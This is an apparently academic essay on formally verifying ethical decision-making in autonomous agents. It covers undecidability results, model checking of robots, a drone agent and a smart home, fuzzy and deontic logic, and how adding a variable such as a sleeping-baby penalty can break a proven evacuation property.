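Later experiments support their doubts. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4. Participants first rated the evaluations without knowing the source, and rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. They then identified the source better than chance, so GPT-4 failed as an imitation. Neither result indicates what GPT-4 would decide in a case the participants did not see.

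A system can also give good verdicts while being poor at noticing what matters morally. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticises earlier tests for using ready-made scenarios that already highlight the moral features. In scenarios that buried those features among irrelevant details, several of the language models tested did significantly worse than people at finding them. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) points to a similar gap, between the judgements models give and the motives they attribute to people. Antipov's review of the moral Turing test and its variants, *The Moral Turing Test* (2025), also identifies imitation as one of their problems.

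Still, the smart home is a difficult case for Arnold and Scheutz, because its designers misjudged what it would do even though its norms were explicit and its reasoning was open to inspection. Transparency made a proof possible, but somebody still had to state the constraint and run the check. Unlike that check, a human examiner can notice a terrible answer that no constraint covers.

A system with 20 true-or-false inputs has 1,048,576 possible situations, and an examiner who asks 100 questions sees only 100 of them. I would use such conversations to find constraints that nobody had thought of, and verification to show that the system meets them.

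### What undecidability rules out

A more basic objection is that verification is mathematically impossible. It rests on Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. A property is decidable if one algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Rice proved that the only decidable properties of behavior are trivial ones, which either all programs have or none do. "Always evacuates in a fire" is not trivial, because some programs have this property and others don't.

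*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal version of the proof, which also works for the smart home. Suppose a verifier V can determine, for any program, whether it always evacuates the house in a fire. An engineer could then write a house program that runs V on its own code and does the opposite of V's result. If V returns "yes", the program doesn't evacuate the house in a fire, and if V returns "no", it does. V is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

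Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not an answer about a particular one. He adds that it does not cover traits that depend on how a machine computes. For instance, a checker can easily count a program's internal states. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that guarantees from program-verification systems "can never be total", which is right about a tool meant for all programs but would be wrong about a proof for one small house.

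*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives an ethical example of the limit. A villain who says she has reformed delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must let her go if the software is safe, and detain her if the software could, on any input, send a train towards workers on the track. She hands over the complete source code, so the robot has all the information, and exactly one choice is right. But no algorithm can make the right choice for every program she might have written.

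The difficulty remains even if she truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly. She could hide some other program, B, inside it. Given an input of n characters, the software runs B for n steps and misdirects the train if and only if B finishes in that time. A dangerous input therefore exists exactly when B eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether B eventually finishes for every B, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

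### What remains provable

Building systems that always halt, as Melo and colleagues recommend, does not by itself resolve the problem, although their title suggests they think it does. The software in the railway example always halts, but its inputs can be of any length. When Melo and colleagues work through a neural network, they instead assume inputs of a fixed size, L bits, so there are 2ᴸ possible inputs and a checker can in principle try them all.

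The smart home has few enough cases to work out by hand. Two background facts make four situations, and with four options in each there are 16 cases. But the number of cases grows very quickly with more inputs. A 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, or roughly 10¹²⁰, so a checker would need a better method than trying each one.

Melo and colleagues also suggest two ways to avoid the search. Engineers can start with components proved safe and combine them only by operations that preserve safety. Or they can add a filter that tests each output as the system runs and replaces a bad one with a known acceptable one. The filter needs at least one acceptable output for every input. The original smart home had none at night, so a filter that enforced its double-effect conditions would have had no replacement output if the house caught fire then.

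Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that limiting verification to finite systems does not solve the whole problem. He accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. No algorithm, however, can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems of any size. He concludes that no fast verifier can certify every safe system and no unsafe ones.

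Practical tools can still work if they give up the second of these. A tool that sometimes returns "not proved" for a safe system is inconvenient, but it does not certify a dangerous one. Despite their own impossibility result, Englert and colleagues similarly recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The villain would then have to prove that her switch is safe, and the robot would only have to check her proof.

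Gumbau Mezquita's second result concerns systems that rewrite themselves. For some methods of rewriting, no algorithm can determine for every starting program whether the next version will keep a property such as safety. He argues that checking again after each change is no substitute for knowing in advance, since the new version may act before the check is complete.

This is a serious difficulty for a system that modifies itself while running, but less so for designers who add a variable by hand. A proof about f does not automatically carry over to f′, but the designers can finish writing f′ and check it before installing it, while f continues to control the house.

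## Checking an ethical agent against every combination of inputs

Designers can test an ethical agent against every combination of inputs using model checking, which automatically searches every possible run of a formal model for violations of a stated property. It suits ethical decision systems because the part that makes the ethical choice is often small, even if the robot around it is complicated.

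### How the search works

Researchers have mostly used the method on BDI agents. These are programs organised around beliefs (stored information about the world), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (goals the program is currently pursuing), with rules that determine what to do next. The search works as follows:

1. Engineers separate the agent from the sensors, motors and simulations around it.
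2. They list every piece of information that can reach the agent from outside, such as "a human is close to danger".
3. They replace the outside world with a stand-in that can supply any combination of that information.
4. They write the design constraint as a formula.
5. The checker runs the agent on one combination and tests the formula as it goes. When the run ends, or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last point where different information could have arrived and tries that instead.
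6. If the formula fails, the checker returns the run as a counterexample. If the search finishes without a failure, the property holds for the model.

The result covers anything the agent might be told, but says nothing about whether what it is told is true.

The three main verifications of ethical agents all use MCAPL, a framework for checking agent programs. Its AIL toolkit lets engineers write interpreters for agent languages in Java, and its checker, AJPF, explores every run of a program written in one of those languages. AJPF can examine the running program itself, while most model checkers examine a separate description of it. This avoids errors caused by a mismatch between the description and the program, but it makes the search much slower.

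### What one more variable costs

In a system that compares several actions, a new true-or-false variable more than doubles the number of combinations, because it usually has a separate value for each action. For example, suppose a system predicts several yes/no outcomes for each of four actions:

| Outcomes predicted per action | Yes/no inputs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
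| 6 | 24 | 16,777,216 |

Adding one outcome doubles the number of combinations four times, multiplying it by 16. The checker saves some work by skipping states it has already checked, but this growth is still the main limit on the method.

### The consequence engine

Winfield's group built a "consequence engine" for small wheeled robots. One robot heads for a target while others, standing in for humans, move towards a hole. The engine simulates each action the robot could take and scores the predicted results, with 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. Because a collision scores lower than a fall, the robot can get in a human's way to prevent a fall. It always succeeded with one human, but with two it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

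Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in Java so that AJPF could check it. They placed the robot and two humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, and gave each human a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at each time step. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the second human. It did prove the weaker property that if the robot believes either human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never later believes that they have fallen in.

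They also exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second did in 71.9% of cases. These figures differ greatly from the results with real robots, mainly because the grid was so crude. The robot could cross the grid in one move, and its first move always took it to a far corner, which put the hole between it and the second human.

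Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without a grid. They replaced it with four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. The checker proved that the engine selects an action that drops the human into the hole only if every other action would too, and that it lets the robot fall only if every alternative involves the robot falling, the human falling or the human colliding.

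A new variable could break the first of these properties. Suppose the designers add two lesser harms to the human, being startled and being blocked, and give each 4 points, the same as a collision. The engine adds up the points for the human, so an action that causes all three lesser harms scores 12, while one that causes only a fall scores 10. If one action causes only a fall and the other three each cause all three lesser harms, the engine selects the action that causes the fall. A new search would return this case as a counterexample, even though the score for falling hasn't changed.

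### The aircraft agent ETHAN

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes the first version of ETHAN, which controls an uncrewed aircraft. ETHAN normally uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If it has no plan, or its plan isn't working, it requests new plans from a route planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate.

Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation. ETHAN compares plans one rank at a time from the highest down, as Drechsler and Plump's program does with its priorities. In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site:

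| Plan | Concerns it might violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | Damage to infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), flying too low (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people | Hitting people (5), flying too low (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Damage to infrastructure (4), flying too low (2) |

ETHAN rules out the field with people at rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4, and ETHAN rules out the one with the power lines at rank 3, so it chooses the road.

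The verification used a scenario in which another aircraft, the intruder, approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the intruder may keep coming. The planner then offers three alternatives. A left turn breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2). A return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same collision risk and also violates concerns of ranks 2 and 3. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail.

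It proved four properties, one for each concern. Roughly, if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties do not guarantee that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Once the left turn has failed, returning to base and landing both violate the rank 4 concern, but landing adds two more violations. An agent that wrongly chose to land would still satisfy all four properties. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, report a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

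### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

Bremner and colleagues checked the ethical layer of a working robot. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human. In one experiment, the human walked towards a dangerous object while ordering the robot to walk to it too. The robot intercepted the human first, then obeyed the order.

The layer compares tasks in pairs, first on danger to the human (hd), then on the robot's orders (ro), then on danger to the robot (rd). Two tasks that are both good enough on a measure count as equal on it. If they are equal on all three, walking distance or waiting time breaks the tie.

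In the formulas below, "1 ≺hd 2" means that task 1 is better than task 2 for the human's safety. □ means "always", B means that the agent believes something, and P means that the program has calculated it. The direction of ≺ varies in the published formulas, so these versions follow the published wording.

| Law | Property in words | Property in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| First | The other task is never better for the human than the chosen one | □(B chosen(1) → ¬P(2 ≺hd 1)) |
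| Second | If the other task follows orders better, it is worse for the human | □((B chosen(1) ∧ P(2 ≺ro 1)) → P(1 ≺hd 2)) |
| Third | If the other task is safer for the robot, it is worse for orders or for the human | □((B chosen(1) ∧ P(2 ≺rd 1)) → (P(1 ≺ro 2) ∨ P(1 ≺hd 2))) |

The checker took 43 to 52 seconds to prove each property in a model with two tasks and 1,192 states. Bremner and colleagues stopped the search with three tasks after a week.

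Adding the third task greatly increases the number of cases. For each pair of tasks, each of the three laws can favour one task, the other or neither, which gives 3³ = 27 results. The tie-breaker doubles this to 54. The human may or may not be close to danger, which doubles the total again. Two tasks form one pair, so they give 2 × 54 = 108 cases. Three tasks form three pairs, so they give 2 × 54³ = 314,928.

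All three properties start with "if this task is chosen", so a robot that never chose anything would satisfy them. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that the robot eventually chooses a task, where ◇ means "eventually":

◇(B chosen(1) ∨ B chosen(2) ∨ B chosen(3))

The checker quickly found a counterexample. The stand-in world could report that task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. No task is then best, so the program selects none. The property holds only if the preference relations are transitive, so that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. Dennis repeats this condition in her slides.

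Bremner and colleagues then restricted the stand-in world by assuming that each separate comparison and the combined ordering are transitive, and that no two tasks can each beat the other. With these assumptions, the checker took about three days to prove that the robot eventually chooses one of three tasks. It also proved the three laws, in 64 to 76 hours each, with 1,708,076 states.

They give informal proofs that their robot's comparisons meet these assumptions. But a small change to how the robot reads a variable could break them. Suppose designers replace the "good enough" threshold with a tolerance, so that two tasks count as equally safe for the human if their distances from danger differ by less than 0.5 metres:

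| Task | Human's distance from danger | How well it follows orders |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 m | Worst |
| B | 0.9 m | Middle |
| C | 0.6 m | Best |

A beats C on safety because they differ by 0.6 metres. B ties with A on safety and beats it on orders, and C ties with B on safety and beats it on orders. Each task loses to another, so the robot has no best task, even though the comparisons on safety and on orders are each transitive. An engineer could easily think this tolerance was harmless.

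The proof also covers only three tasks, while the robot in the rescue experiments compared five, two from its normal controller and three from the planner. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner generates three. I think the result probably extends to five, since each law compares only two tasks at a time, but the checker did not establish that.

Repeating the proof after adding a variable takes little human effort, because software automatically translates the robot's decision rules for the checker. The problem is computer time, because a new law would add a comparison with up to 19 possible transitive results for three tasks. If the time grew in proportion, a 64-hour search would take about seven weeks.

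### Fuzzy rules for a care robot

Some ethical inputs are matters of degree. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, by Abeer Dyoub and Francesca Lisi, gives the example of a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot scores the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10. Fuzzy logic lets each score belong partly to a category, so a severity score can be "high" to degree 0.9. Nine rules turn the two scores into a low, medium or high risk, and three more use the risk to decide whether the robot accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again now.

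Dyoub and Lisi translate these 12 rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which markers move from conditions to conclusions as rules take effect. They then check a graph of all the reachable arrangements of markers for missing links between rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules, and find none of these structural errors in the care robot.

But comparing the rules with a reference model discussed with domain experts showed that the rules were missing an input, the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine. The robot originally accepted every refusal with a low immediate risk, but the revised rules also require the long-term consequences to be low. The new input has three levels, so the nine combinations of inputs become 27. In eight of these, the robot now tries again later instead of accepting the refusal.

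Even with the missing input added, the revised model passed only one of the experts' two numerical tests. In the first, high severity had degree 0.9 and a bad mental condition had degree 0.8. The method multiplies the smaller degree by the rule's certainty, 0.9, which gives a high risk of degree 0.72. This passed because the experts required more than 0.70. In the second test, they also required more than 0.70 for "try again later", but the model gave it only 0.64.

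### Proofs in deontic temporal logic

The temporal formulas for Asimov's laws describe what a system does, whereas deontic logic describes what it ought to do, using operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). Forbidding something is the same as requiring its opposite, so F(φ) is equivalent to O(¬φ). Deontic temporal logic adds operators for time, such as G for "always". *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses this combined logic to state rules for collecting and modelling financial data in mental health research.

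In this notation, the failed smart-home evacuation violated the requirement G(fire → O(evacuate)), which makes evacuation a duty in every fire. To guarantee that the house performs this duty, designers must also prove G(O(evacuate) → evacuate).

Drechsler and Plump describe work by Priya and Rao, who used deontic temporal logic to specify fairness and explainability. They evaluated this approach with automated theorem proving on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A theorem prover derives a property from a logical description of a system, so it doesn't have to run the system on each combination of inputs. But the description has to match the real system, which is hard to achieve for a classifier whose behaviour comes from learned parameters.

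Drechsler and Plump also describe work by Ghosh and Smith, who combine deontic logic with model checking. Ghosh and Smith classify each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and their drone case study allows for changes in the environment.

### Errors outside the proof

Because sensors can be wrong, Bremner and colleagues' robot can follow all three laws and still let the human walk into a dangerous object that the robot failed to detect.

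Predictions can be wrong too. In one rescue, the robot's simulation misjudged travel times, so the robot approached from the side instead of meeting the human on its path. It still prevented the harm because the ethical layer re-evaluated its choice about once a second. In a later experiment, an extra rule that favoured waiting longer at the meeting point led to a better interception.

A proof also does not show that the designers ranked the values correctly. The published code for ETHAN contains an accidental example. When the drone's brakes fail on the runway, the text ranks hitting a manned aircraft as the worst violation and damaging the drone as the mildest, but the code listing reverses these ranks. This may be a printing error, because according to the text the agent turned left and avoided the manned aircraft. But an agent that used the printed ranks would continue straight towards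 the manned aircraft, and a checker would correctly report that it had chosen the least unethical plan under its policy.

Translating the program into a model can introduce further errors. Bremner and colleagues' robot runs Python, but AJPF checked a Java model of its decision rules. For full assurance, they recommend a checker that works directly on Python.

They suggest run-time verification for doubtful assumptions about the world, in which a monitor watches the system while it operates. Engineers write the assumptions once, and software uses them to generate both the model of the world that the checker needs and the monitor for the robot. If an assumption proves false during operation, the monitor detects that the proof no longer applies, and the system can react. Monitoring takes much less computing time than repeating a three-day search. Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical reasoning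 often has to work in real time, so this difference matters.

Farrell and colleagues describe monitors on other autonomous systems. Monitors on a robot for removing space debris detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on physical hardware also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed to be met in simulation. In a simulated warehouse, another monitor checked the distance between a robot and a human worker.

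A monitor can detect only violations that somebody has specified and the system can measure, so it will miss a bad ranking of values. Bremner and colleagues' robot therefore also has an "ethical black box", which records the robot's beliefs, the scores for each task and the comparisons used to choose between tasks. People can use these records to find out which law or threshold produced a bad decision, but only after the robot has made it.

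## Adding new contexts under stated conditions

Model checking finds a fault after designers have made a change, but designers can also limit in advance what a change can affect. Dennis and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. Their program, JUNO, keeps a standard ethical encoding and alters parts of it only while a stated condition holds. JUNO puts the ethical reasoner HERA inside an agent that works from beliefs. The MCAPL Project distributes JUNO with the AJPF model checker.

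### Guard conditions and update functions

A situation is one particular time, place and set of people. A context is a set of situations similar enough that one encoding suits them all. One situation can belong to several contexts. For example, a fire at night can belong to both a fire context and a night context.

A context specification is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard condition φ is a formula that is true whenever the context applies. The update function f takes an ethical encoding and returns the version that suits the context.

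Dennis and colleagues begin with a program that saves electricity. It gives 1 point for having the lights off. It subtracts 10 points for poor visibility during the day and evening, but nothing at night, when people don't need to see. Every ten minutes the program checks for lights that are on, and switches one off if the result would score above zero.

| Time | Does switching off make it hard to see? | Score | Result |
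|---|---|---|---|
| Day | No | 1 | Off |
| Evening | Yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | Stays on |
| Night | Yes | 1 + 0 = 1 | Off |

JUNO can evaluate guards quickly because it treats anything it has no belief about as false. As a result, if the smoke detector fails, the guard "fire" is false and the house continues to operate as if there were no fire.

### One reasoning cycle

JUNO stores its standard encoding in a default model. In the example of a house that controls its lights and can evacuate its residents, being safe adds 50 points, being able to see adds 10, and using electricity subtracts 1. Safety is the only goal, and the model records that safety benefits the residents.

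The day context adds one background fact, that people can see without the lights. The night context reduces the value of seeing to 0, puts a cost of 1 on being awake, and records that being awake is bad for the residents.

Suppose that night has fallen, there is no fire, and everyone is asleep with the lights off. JUNO then goes through six phases:

1. **Perception.** It adds the belief "night" and deletes earlier perceptions that no longer hold, such as "day".
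2. **Inference.** Its rules derive further beliefs, which can include a duty to do something later.
3. **Model update.** It discards the model from the previous cycle, returns to the default and applies every update function whose guard is true. Here only the night update applies.
4. **Ethical reasoning.** HERA determines which actions are permissible. Leaving the lights off scores 50 and turning them on scores 50 + 0 − 1 = 49, or 48 if the light wakes people. The utilitarian version permits only the highest total, so the lights stay off.
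5. **Action.** JUNO carries out a permissible action, or does nothing if there isn't one.
6. **Clean-up.** It removes beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as a duty it has just performed.

In the evening neither context applies, so turning on the lights scores 50 + 10 − 1 = 59, and leaving them off scores 50. During the day people can see with or without the lights, so turning them on still scores 59, but leaving them off scores 60.

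Every cycle starts again from the default, so the penalty for being awake at night cannot carry over into the morning. The cycle also guarantees that HERA has approved every action JUNO takes except doing nothing. This exception matters in a fire because JUNO leaves people where they are if the encoding forbids every option, as the double-effect version of the house did at night.

### The consistency rule

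When several contexts apply at once, JUNO applies their update functions one after another. If two of them gave the same consequence different values, the result would depend on their order. Dennis and colleagues prevent this with a consistency rule, which covers any two contexts whose guards can be true together:

- if both set the utility of the same consequence, they must give it the same number;
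- if both state how something affects the same person, they must agree on whether the effect is good or bad.

In the electricity-saving program, the evening context sets poor visibility to −10 and the night context sets it to 0. To follow the rule, the designers must make sure that the two guards never overlap. They could write the second guard as "night and not evening".

If the contexts are consistent, JUNO needs to process each one only once per cycle, so the method scales well as contexts are added. But the rule only compares contexts with one another. A new context that reduced the value of safety from 50 to 0 would pass unless an overlapping context gave safety a different value. The rule also doesn't check for conflicts between goals, so one context could add the goal of keeping everyone in bed while another added the goal of getting everyone outside.

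### The smart-home case study

The main test of JUNO grew out of the poster *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018). In the scenario, it is nearly Christmas and a mother has not wrapped her presents. A video game would keep her child quiet, but playing it is modelled as bad for the child. The smart home system can turn on the game, turn it on and remind the mother about the presents, or do nothing.

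The three ethical theories lead to different decisions. The utilitarian reasoner turns on the game, since the mother will then watch her favourite television show, which scores higher than wrapping. The Kantian reasoner adds the reminder, because wrapped presents will benefit the child. The doctrine of double effect permits neither action, because both use a bad effect to obtain a good one.

In the version for JUNO, the house can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate. Its contexts cover daytime, being awake at night, fire, noisy children, and a parent who wants to watch television or wrap presents. The utilitarian agent does nothing on a normal day and turns on the lights in the evening. The two agents differ over the console:

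| Context | Utilitarian agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy children, parent wants to watch television | Console on | Console stays off |
| Noisy children, parent wants to wrap presents | Console on | Console on |
| Fire, whatever else is happening | Evacuate | Evacuate |

The Kantian agent does not allow anyone to be used merely as a means. In HERA, an action uses someone as a means if it affects them on the way to its goal, and treats them as an end if one of its goals benefits them. Keeping the children quiet so that someone can watch a television programme affects them, but the goal doesn't benefit them. The agent refuses to turn the console on for this purpose even in the evening, when the model counts gaming as good for the children, because their enjoyment is a side effect and not a goal. The default model counts wrapped presents as good for the children, so the agent may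 turn the console on to get the presents wrapped.

The Kantian principle only rules out actions, so on a quiet evening it would permit evacuating the house as readily as turning on the lights. For the tests, Dennis and colleagues therefore used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions.

They then used AJPF to check one safety property:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

The checker proved that whenever the utilitarian or the Kantian agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The checker varied the truth of the guards to cover every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change.

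The formula sets no deadline, so an attempt an hour later would satisfy it, and it does not require the attempt to succeed. Still, this is the sort of requirement that Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan want machine ethics to take more seriously. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, they criticize the field for relying on toy examples and concentrating on dilemmas, when many people mainly want to know whether a household robot will respond to an emergency.

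The proof is most useful when users can change the encoding themselves. Parents who change their minds about screen time can adjust a value and see what happens, but nobody should test a change to fire safety by trial and error. If a change breaks the property, the checker returns a situation in which the house fails to evacuate. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat the checks while in use and warn people when the new values conflict with standard ethics.

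### A new variable: the sleeping baby

An update function can change utilities, effects on people, goals and background facts. It cannot add an action, a variable or a person whose interests count, and it cannot change a causal mechanism. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, identifies the same limit in HERA, where a human has to build the causal models and the agent cannot revise them when it meets new information or a new context. A context made from existing variables therefore needs only a guard and an update, but someone has to edit the default model to add a new variable.

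Suppose, in an example that Dennis and colleagues do not discuss, that parents want the house to let their baby sleep. The designers have to add three things to the default model:

- a background variable, "baby asleep", and a sensor to supply it;
- a consequence, "baby woken", with a utility of 0;
- a mechanism, baby woken := baby asleep, and the house evacuates.

The parents can then add a context with the guard "baby asleep" that sets the utility of "baby woken" to −60. They might choose 60 because it far exceeds the 10 points for being able to see, and not think about the 50 points for safety. No other context sets a value for "baby woken", so the new context satisfies the consistency rule.

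Now a fire breaks out at night. Assume that people can leave without the lights and that an evacuation wakes everyone.

| Option | Safe | Residents awake | Baby woken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 50 | −1 | −60 | −11 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent stays. Even during a daytime nap, evacuating scores 10 points less than staying. If the baby is already awake, evacuating at night scores 49 and the house responds correctly. A tester who never simulated a fire with a sleeping baby would therefore miss the fault.

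Model checking would expose it, because the search includes a run in which the baby stays asleep and the house never evacuates. In other runs the baby wakes on its own, the penalty disappears and the house evacuates in the next cycle. Those runs satisfy the formula, but a single failing run disproves the property.

The fire context can't repair this by setting "baby woken" back to 0. There can be a fire while the baby is asleep, and the two contexts would then disagree, which the consistency rule forbids. The designers could instead narrow the new guard to "baby asleep and no fire". Or they could put the −60 in the default model and let the fire context replace it with 0, as the case study does with the small negative value of leaving the house. Both repairs work for fires, but somebody would have to remember to add the same exception for a carbon monoxide leak.

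In the Kantian agent, the fault could take a different form, unrelated to the number 60. If the designers list the baby as a separate person and model waking the baby as a necessary step towards safety, the evacuation uses the baby as a means. The agent then forbids the evacuation unless the designers also record that safety benefits the baby. The default model includes that benefit only for "residents".

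### A cap or a strict ranking

Designers could prevent this kind of failure by capping the new penalty. If waking the baby subtracts p points, evacuating in a night fire scores 50 − 1 − p, which beats staying only if p is below 49. At 49 the two options tie, and the utilitarian reasoner permits both.

A cap on each penalty is not enough if there can be several. Suppose another context adds a penalty of 30 points for waking a grandparent who is recovering from surgery, and waking the baby also subtracts 30. Both penalties are well below 49, but together they bring the evacuation's score back to −11. The designers need to limit the sum of all the penalties an evacuation could incur, plus any benefits people would get only by staying. They also have to recalculate this limit whenever someone changes the value of safety.

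The cap of 49 also assumes that the fire is certain. JUNO works with plain beliefs, but in a version that weighs outcomes by their probability, staying would be worth 50(1 − q), where q is the probability of a fire. With a penalty of 48, evacuating is worth 1 point, so the house evacuates only if q is above 98%. For it to evacuate at a 10% chance of fire, the designers would have to keep the penalty below 4.

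The other safeguard is to rank safety above every other value, so that no quantity of lesser concerns can outweigh it. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a general form of this method, which they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority, although it may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less.

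For instance, a car may cross a double line to avoid an obstacle, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line. A rulebook for the house could look like this:

| Rule, highest priority first | Evacuate | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody remains in danger | 0 | 1 |
| The baby sleeps | 1 | 0 |
| The house saves electricity | 0 | 0 |

The top rule settles the choice, so it makes no difference how heavily the parents weigh the baby's sleep.

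Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "potentially destructive", and they prove when it is harmless. As with Drechsler and Plump's duties, a new rule ranked below all the others can only separate outcomes that used to tie or that the old rulebook left unranked. If the baby's sleep is placed above electricity, as in the table, only part of this guarantee holds. A quiet heater that uses more power might now rank above a noisy one, but the new rule cannot reverse any choice that the danger rule settles.

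To let cars adapt to local driving habits, engineers rank the safety rules highest and have the cars learn less important behavior from data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. According to Censi and colleagues, even deliberately corrupted data could not then compromise safety. This holds only if the highest-ranked rules measure danger correctly.

A strict ranking has the opposite fault to a cap. If the danger rule measured probability instead of giving a yes or no, a 0.1% chance of fire from burnt toast would get everyone out of bed, since any reduction in danger would outrank any amount of sleep. For a house with a yes-or-no fire alarm, the ranking looks like the better safeguard, because the designers do not have to recalculate it when they add the next penalty. However, they would have to replace JUNO's utilitarian reasoner, which adds everything up. With either safeguard,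 they can still check the result against the evacuation property, which, like legal constraints, belongs to the group Dennis calls "sanity checking".

### When contexts conflict

Dennis and colleagues do not say what a system should do when two contexts require different values. Their general definition allows for a method of resolving conflicts, but JUNO requires that no conflicts occur. If homework time makes gaming bad and a parent's television programme makes it good, a person has to rewrite the guards.

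One way to settle such conflicts is defeasible logic, in which exceptions can override general rules. Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, attach a priority relation to the rules, so that designers can add an exception without rewriting the rules it overrides. They test their program on the case of Mrs A, an 88-year-old who may have fatal stomach bleeding and refuses treatment. Her anaemia casts doubt on her capacity to decide, so the program disregards the refusal. It recommends that the doctor treat her and consult her next of kin. When the researchers add that she refused through a living will, the program no longer recommends any action.

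The fact that a patient has a living will takes effect through one rule, "a patient with a living will is in their right mind", which overrides the rule about anaemia. This rule applies regardless of the will's contents. Suppose a patient requests every possible treatment in a living will, then refuses treatment while confused. Under the same rules, the system would honour the refusal. The priority relation determines which rule applies, but the designers still have to check what else the new fact changes.

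A more drastic approach is to remove conflicts before deployment. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) assumes that an agent with conflicting norms must drop some of them permanently, and looks for a method of choosing which ones. The agent then needs no normative reasoning while it runs, but it loses the dropped norms even in situations where they would not have conflicted.

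Context can also affect how much weight an entire ethical theory should get. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) imagine a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many others may need. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on a hurried forecast of how long the blockade will last. They therefore give utilitarianism less weight when judging that action, but not when judging the patient's rescue, which has an outcome the robot can predict.

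They prove that such adjustments can overturn a unanimous verdict. With invented numbers, suppose two theories have equal weight and both prefer action A to action B:

| | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Total with equal weights | Total after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The context makes the utilitarian forecast for A unreliable, so its weight falls to 0.1 for A only. B now wins, although both theories still rank A higher. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not think the result is necessarily a mistake. But if a designer had proved that the system always follows a unanimous verdict, that proof would no longer hold once the context was added.

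### Whose values count

Dennis and colleagues also leave open whose values the encoding should contain. They ask who gets consulted, who gets left out, when society's values should override an individual's, and what happens if the encoding fails to capture people's values. They acknowledge that designers could use the same guards to make a system behave unethically in chosen contexts.

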